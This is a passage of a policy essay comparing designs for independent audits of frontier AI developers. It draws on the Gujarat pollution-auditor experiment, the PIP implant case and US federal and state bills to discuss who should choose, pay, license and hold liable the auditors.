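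The auditors' own accounts are more favourable. KPMG's staff stress how much work platforms have done to comply, and cite the negative reports as a reason not to relax. Those 18 reports show that paid auditors don't approve everything. But the criticism about systemic risk still stands, because a platform can get a negative opinion for an inadequate complaints form while nobody looks hard at its effect on elections. KPMG also notes that regulators still concentrate on the systemic-risk articles, which should push auditors to examine them more closely.

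The European Commission's rules for auditors describe the audits as one of several sources of information for regulators. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect audit, provided that regulators use the other sources.

### Why publication matters

The EU obtained reports from all 19 services, while New York City does not know how many to expect, probably mainly because the two laws decide who is covered in different ways. The Commission designates each platform by name, based on its number of users, so a missing report would be obvious. In New York, an employer can privately decide that its software does not "substantially assist" anyone. Illinois's thresholds for computation and revenue leave less room for interpretation, although outsiders often don't know how much computation a developer has used.

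Both laws also let outsiders see at least part of the results, and much of what is known about the audits' faults comes from these disclosures. Gerchick and colleagues could object to the random scores because the auditor had described the method. The Comptroller could compare the city's review with a second one because the 32 companies had posted their audits. In Illinois, such criticism will depend on how much the developers redact.

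In New York, having to publish audits gives employers with bad results a reason to hide them. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on a public website. An employer could still claim that the law doesn't cover its tool, but it could no longer replace an old audit unnoticed by posting the new one at the same web address, as some employers did. The agency would also see which employers had stopped submitting audits. The researchers found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them.

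## Who should choose, pay and license the auditors?

Employers in New York choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools. Large platforms do the same under the Digital Services Act, and so will frontier developers in Illinois. An auditor in this position has a reason to be lenient even if the client never asks, because a client that dislikes a report can hire someone else next year.

The problem has already come up with AI. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". AI auditors also have very few clients. An accounting firm with 500 equally large audit clients loses 0.2% of its audit income when one leaves, but an AI auditor with four equally large clients loses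 25%.

### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants needed a private auditor to measure their emissions every year and report them to the state regulator. The plants normally chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly put about half of them under new rules:

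- Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Although the experiment changed only the auditing, the plants then polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants.

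Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the false reports came largely from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest people.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show, for example, how well random assignment would work without repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because a second technician can measure the same chimney. A second auditor could check a claim that a developer ran 38 of its 40 promised safety tests. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, and it is hard to reward accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

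### The breast implants that passed their audits

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women, and for years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Throughout that time, PIP's quality system was certified by TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP had chosen and paid. TÜV announced its visits, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

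A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a body with evidence that a device might break the rules had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. Under the ruling, national law determines when patients can claim compensation.

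Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV had had no such evidence. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent in a case brought by other patients.

The EU has since tightened the law for medical devices. Under a 2017 regulation, notified bodies must make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits of the quality management system but does not require any of them to be unannounced.

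Changing who picks the auditor would not have been enough to stop PIP. A randomly assigned auditor who announced each visit and read only the company's written procedures could also have missed the silicone. An auditor of a frontier developer needs evidence like the invoices in the Schmitt case, such as records of chip use to compare with the developer's declared training runs.

### Five ways to arrange it

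The table compares the main American designs with the Gujarat experiment.

| Design | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Government approval of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | None |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developer | Developer, apparently | Licence, for the largest developers' assessments |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Normally the company that wants an audit | Normally the same company | Register, plus a higher status for some |
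| ASSURE Act (California bill) | State | Not yet clear | The state assigns evaluators |
| Gujarat experiment | Regulator, at random | Central pool | Existing approval by the regulator |

Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor. The state's conflict-of-interest rules prevent an obvious bribe, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again. If an annual audit costs $1.5 million, an auditor who keeps the client for five more years earns another $7.5 million.

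If developers choose their own auditors, they can pick specialists who suit their models, and they may cooperate more willingly with people they trust to protect their secrets. The state also doesn't have to run a pool of auditors. Lawmakers could keep many of these advantages and still weaken the conflict of interest, for instance by requiring a three-year contract that the developer can't cancel without the regulator's consent, followed by a change of auditor. The EU already makes listed companies change their financial auditors, generally after ten years.

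The amended AI Act also contains a compromise. For some AI systems of large companies, the Commission assigns the notified body and the provider pays it.

### Licensed auditors: the federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It relies on *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that the government recognises to check AI developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Frontier developers with revenues above $500 million would have to hire an IVO to check whether their frameworks were good enough and whether they followed them.

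The two representatives and four colleagues turned part of the draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill separates the two questions and applies the harder one only to the largest companies.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
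| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework | The same audit, plus an assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party | A licensed IVO, for the assessment |

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin defends the spending thresholds as a way to spare start-ups. But a developer needs an audit only if it meets both thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would not need one.

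The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, which a developer can pass with a lax framework. The IVO's assessment addresses that weakness, because the IVO must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

A profitable model could pass this test even if it is very dangerous. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. If each life counts as $10 million, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model passes easily. Most people would probably not accept that risk. The Commerce Department could write stricter rules for assessments, but the bill doesn't require it to. An expert on biological weapons may also know little about estimating a model's economic benefits.

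The reporting rules are stronger than those in Illinois. The IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for softer wording after seeing the final version. Federal officials can demand the full text. If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, within 72 hours.

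To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would take over the licensing role that the draft gave to CAISI. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that:

- submitted a misleading plan or seriously departed from its plan;
- lost its independence;
- used methods that technology had made obsolete;
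- broke its other duties under the act; or
- approved models whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate.

In the last case, an IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to be strict, perhaps too strict. An IVO that recommends 200 changes in every report is well protected if something goes wrong, but the developer may not be able to tell which few are important.

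The bill also leaves the basic conflict of interest in place. The developer "shall retain" the IVO, which apparently means that the developer chooses and pays it. An IVO could therefore be officially independent of the AI industry and still get all its income from three AI companies. The bill requires IVOs to report their funding sources, which discloses this dependence but doesn't reduce it.

The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It allows her to give this work regularly to a second IVO but doesn't require it. If she did, the first IVO would know that someone might check its report, which could partly substitute for Gujarat's repeat measurements.

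The draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act would override a narrower set of state rules with no end date. Those rules include requirements for outside audits of catastrophic risk, so the bill would probably end Illinois's audit requirement. A stricter federal check would replace it for very large developers. A smaller company could avoid audits altogether if its revenue exceeded Illinois's threshold but it had spent less than $1 billion on AI.

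Congress has not passed either text. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to introduce the bill again.

### California's standards and register

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

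The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in July. Under that version, an auditor could check an AI system against a minimum standard based on state law, or against an advanced standard for systems that go substantially beyond the minimum. The advanced checks were meant for IVOs, which the committee called "effectively super-auditors". A seven-member commission would have written the standards. In the final law, the state's Government Operations Agency sets the rules for selecting and regulating IVOs, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

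The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes IVOs, sponsored SB 813. Supporters of the bill want the government to set goals and independent experts to check whether AI systems meet them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements written into a statute would soon be obsolete, while a standing body can update them. It also expected the advanced level to give careful developers a credible way to show they do more than the minimum.

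The California Chamber of Commerce replied that seven people could not know enough to oversee standards for everything from healthcare to cybersecurity. It also asked whether the standards would go through the usual public procedure for state rules. TechNet, a trade association, objected that Ohio and Connecticut were working on different schemes and that developers could face conflicting definitions of good practice. Virginia is moving more slowly and is studying whether to license auditors.

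The Chamber's point about expertise was fair, and legislators later moved the work to an agency. TechNet's point is weaker if the standard is voluntary, because developers can ignore it, though that may become hard once large customers ask for it. The Chamber, TechNet and other business groups had also opposed AB 1405, arguing that AI auditors had no common standards or professional rules. That is a reasonable argument against requiring audits immediately, but also a good reason to write the standards.

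The register is due by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. Registered auditors will pay a yearly fee, and people will be able to report auditors' misconduct. Registration is useful, but it is a weaker check than a licence if the state mainly records who the auditors are. Illinois developers must also start hiring auditors a year before the register is due.

### Evaluators that the state assigns

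On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would take the choice of auditor away from the company (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, defined as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses the bill in *RTFB*, notes that it would also lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

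METR's staff already work inside Anthropic, but Anthropic invited them and can end the arrangement. Under AB 1, a developer could not dismiss its evaluators after a critical report. The state's emergency office could also order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The evaluators would therefore know which office to warn, and it would have the power to act.

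Bauer-Kahan's office has not explained in its summary who would pay the evaluators. Even if the developer paid, having the state assign evaluators would remove much of the pressure to please it, because the developer couldn't promise them another contract. A levy on all large developers would be safer. If five developers shared a yearly bill of $40 million in proportion to their research spending, the one responsible for half the total spending would pay $20 million whatever its evaluators wrote.

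State assignment also has risks. Evaluators who spend years in the same office may start to see its staff as colleagues, so the state would need to move them regularly, and each new team would need time to learn the company's systems. Whoever assigns the evaluators could also favour political allies. Encode, a sponsor of AB 1, raised a similar concern about SB 813, under which the governor would have appointed most of the commissioners. The committee responded by giving the legislature two of the appointments. Random assignment from a list of qualified evaluators would be a simpler protection, if the list is long enough.

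California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports the bill, as do some employees of the companies it would regulate. The bill's main legal obstacle is proposed federal legislation. Newsweek notes that the federal draft could conflict with the new California proposals, and the FRONTIER Act's ban on state audit rules appears to cover state-assigned evaluators too.

### Would IVOs compete to be lenient?

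Supporters of IVOs draw on the idea of regulatory markets, which Hadfield and Clark (2023) set out in *Regulatory Markets*. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and companies would have to hire one. Competition should push the regulators to find cheaper and better ways of checking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

Critics worry that companies will shop for the easiest regulator, and there is good evidence that this can happen. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between busy and quiet areas may explain part of the result, but the result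 fits what happened in Gujarat.

Supporters answer that the government can withdraw a lenient IVO's licence. Whether this deters leniency depends mostly on how likely the government is to notice it. Suppose leniency earns an IVO an extra $3 million a year and its licence is worth $20 million. If the chance of getting caught is 5% a year, the expected annual loss is $1 million, so leniency is profitable. At 25%, the expected loss is $5 million, so it isn't. Frequent re-checks therefore matter more than strict revocation rules.

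Auditors can still compete on quality where customers care about the result. A bank that buys a credit tool may prefer one that a strict auditor has approved, because the bank is liable if the tool discriminates. But most victims of a catastrophe would never have chosen the product or the auditor, so the advanced level in California's scheme seems more promising for ordinary products than for the risks that the FRONTIER Act covers.

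### Should auditors or developers get immunity?

The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by a model it assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury resulting from the IVO's "willful misconduct", and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the government's guidance could not be found to have committed such misconduct. The summary of the June draft mentioned no exception to this immunity.

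The case for giving auditors immunity from lawsuits is that few organisations would otherwise take the job. A catastrophe could cost more than $1 billion. An evaluator with 60 staff and $20 million in yearly income could not pay even a tenth of that, and insurers have almost no past cases to base a price on. Fear of lawsuits could also make auditors write vague reports. Victims could still sue the developer, which built the model and usually has far more money.

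But the immunity in the bill is very broad. If an IVO knowingly hid a flaw that later caused $2 billion in damage to a power grid without injuring anyone, the grid's owner could not sue it. The bill would also prevent a negligence ruling like the one in Paris against TÜV. It forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines for breaking the assessment rules apply only to developers. The main penalty for an IVO would be losing its licence.

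Lawmakers could protect honest auditors without granting them immunity. They could cap damages for ordinary mistakes at, say, ten times the audit fee, require insurance up to that amount, and leave auditors fully liable for fraud and gross negligence. A $3 million fee would mean a $30 million cap, which is far too little to compensate the victims of a catastrophe but enough to give the insurer a reason to examine the auditor's methods. It is also odd that the bill gives no immunity to the auditors who check compliance each year, although they may face lawsuits after the same disaster.

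Immunity for the audited company is harder to defend. An early version of SB 813 could have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Such protection would give companies a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme and would reward those that invest in safety. But people harmed by a certified model would lose their claim against the only party able to pay it, and developers would have a strong incentive to seek lenient auditors. If certification reduced a developer's expected legal costs by $100 million, the developer could pay an undemanding auditor $10 million and still save $90 million.

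By July 2026 legislators had moved to a more sensible rule. Under the committee's amendments, an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer could show a court that it had hired a strict auditor and followed its advice, and the victims could show that the audit was superficial.

### Too few experts, and they change jobs

All of these designs need people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them. If 15 developers each had a team the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic, that would take 90 people, not counting anyone who re-checks their work. Random assignment also loses much of its value if only two organisations can do the audits.

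The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this. The largest developers would have at least a year to hire an IVO after the government licenses the first one that can take on a client. An IVO could subcontract work to specialists but would remain responsible for it. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

Changing who pays the auditors could also help. In a policy framework that the California committee quotes, Anthropic proposes government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. It also suggests exploring licences for evaluators. Anthropic would itself be audited, so it has an interest in the details of the system, but the funding proposal would reduce its influence over its auditors.

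Staff who move between auditors and developers create another conflict of interest. An evaluator who hopes for a better-paid job at a developer may avoid annoying it. Evidence from credit rating agencies is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts gave more favourable ratings to companies that later hired them. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues, possibly because accurate work helped them get the job.

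Banning all moves between evaluators and developers would exclude many of the best evaluators, since much of the relevant expertise comes from working at a frontier laboratory. A waiting period is more practical. In US financial auditing, a firm may not audit a company for a year if someone who recently worked on the company's audit for that firm becomes one of its top financial officers. AI evaluators could be required to wait a year, with pay, before joining a developer they had assessed, and two years before assessing a former employer.

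### Should the government inspect developers itself?

Government inspectors can return without the company's permission. Government inspectors uncovered PIP's fraud, and in the Californian study of workplaces, random visits by state inspectors reduced injuries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory tests by a qualified third party and the power to block a dangerous model.

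The FAA also shows that a government that can't hire enough experts may end up relying on the companies it regulates. It delegates much of its certification work to employees of the aircraft manufacturers, partly because it lacks enough specialists. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators criticised the conflicts of interest in this arrangement.

More inspections don't always help either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment by the team that ran the Gujarat audit experiment. The regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff had already been good at finding the worst polluters, and the random visits found fewer extreme cases. A small AI inspectorate should therefore probably use some visits to follow up specific suspicions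 and choose others at random, so that any company could be inspected.

Supporters of private auditors add that governments pay less and hire slowly. The June draft tried to address this by authorising $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and letting it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. Critics of direct inspection also fear political interference, since an administration could go easy on a company it regards as a national champion or harass one that has criticised it. Private auditors are less exposed to such interference, unless the government can revoke their licences at will.

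The government can get much of the benefit without doing the whole audit itself. In Gujarat, private auditors did most of the measuring, while the new system controlled where each auditor went, who paid them and whose readings would be checked. A state with 20 AI specialists would probably do more good by having them assign the auditors for every large developer and repeat a random tenth of the tests than by having them audit two companies thoroughly.
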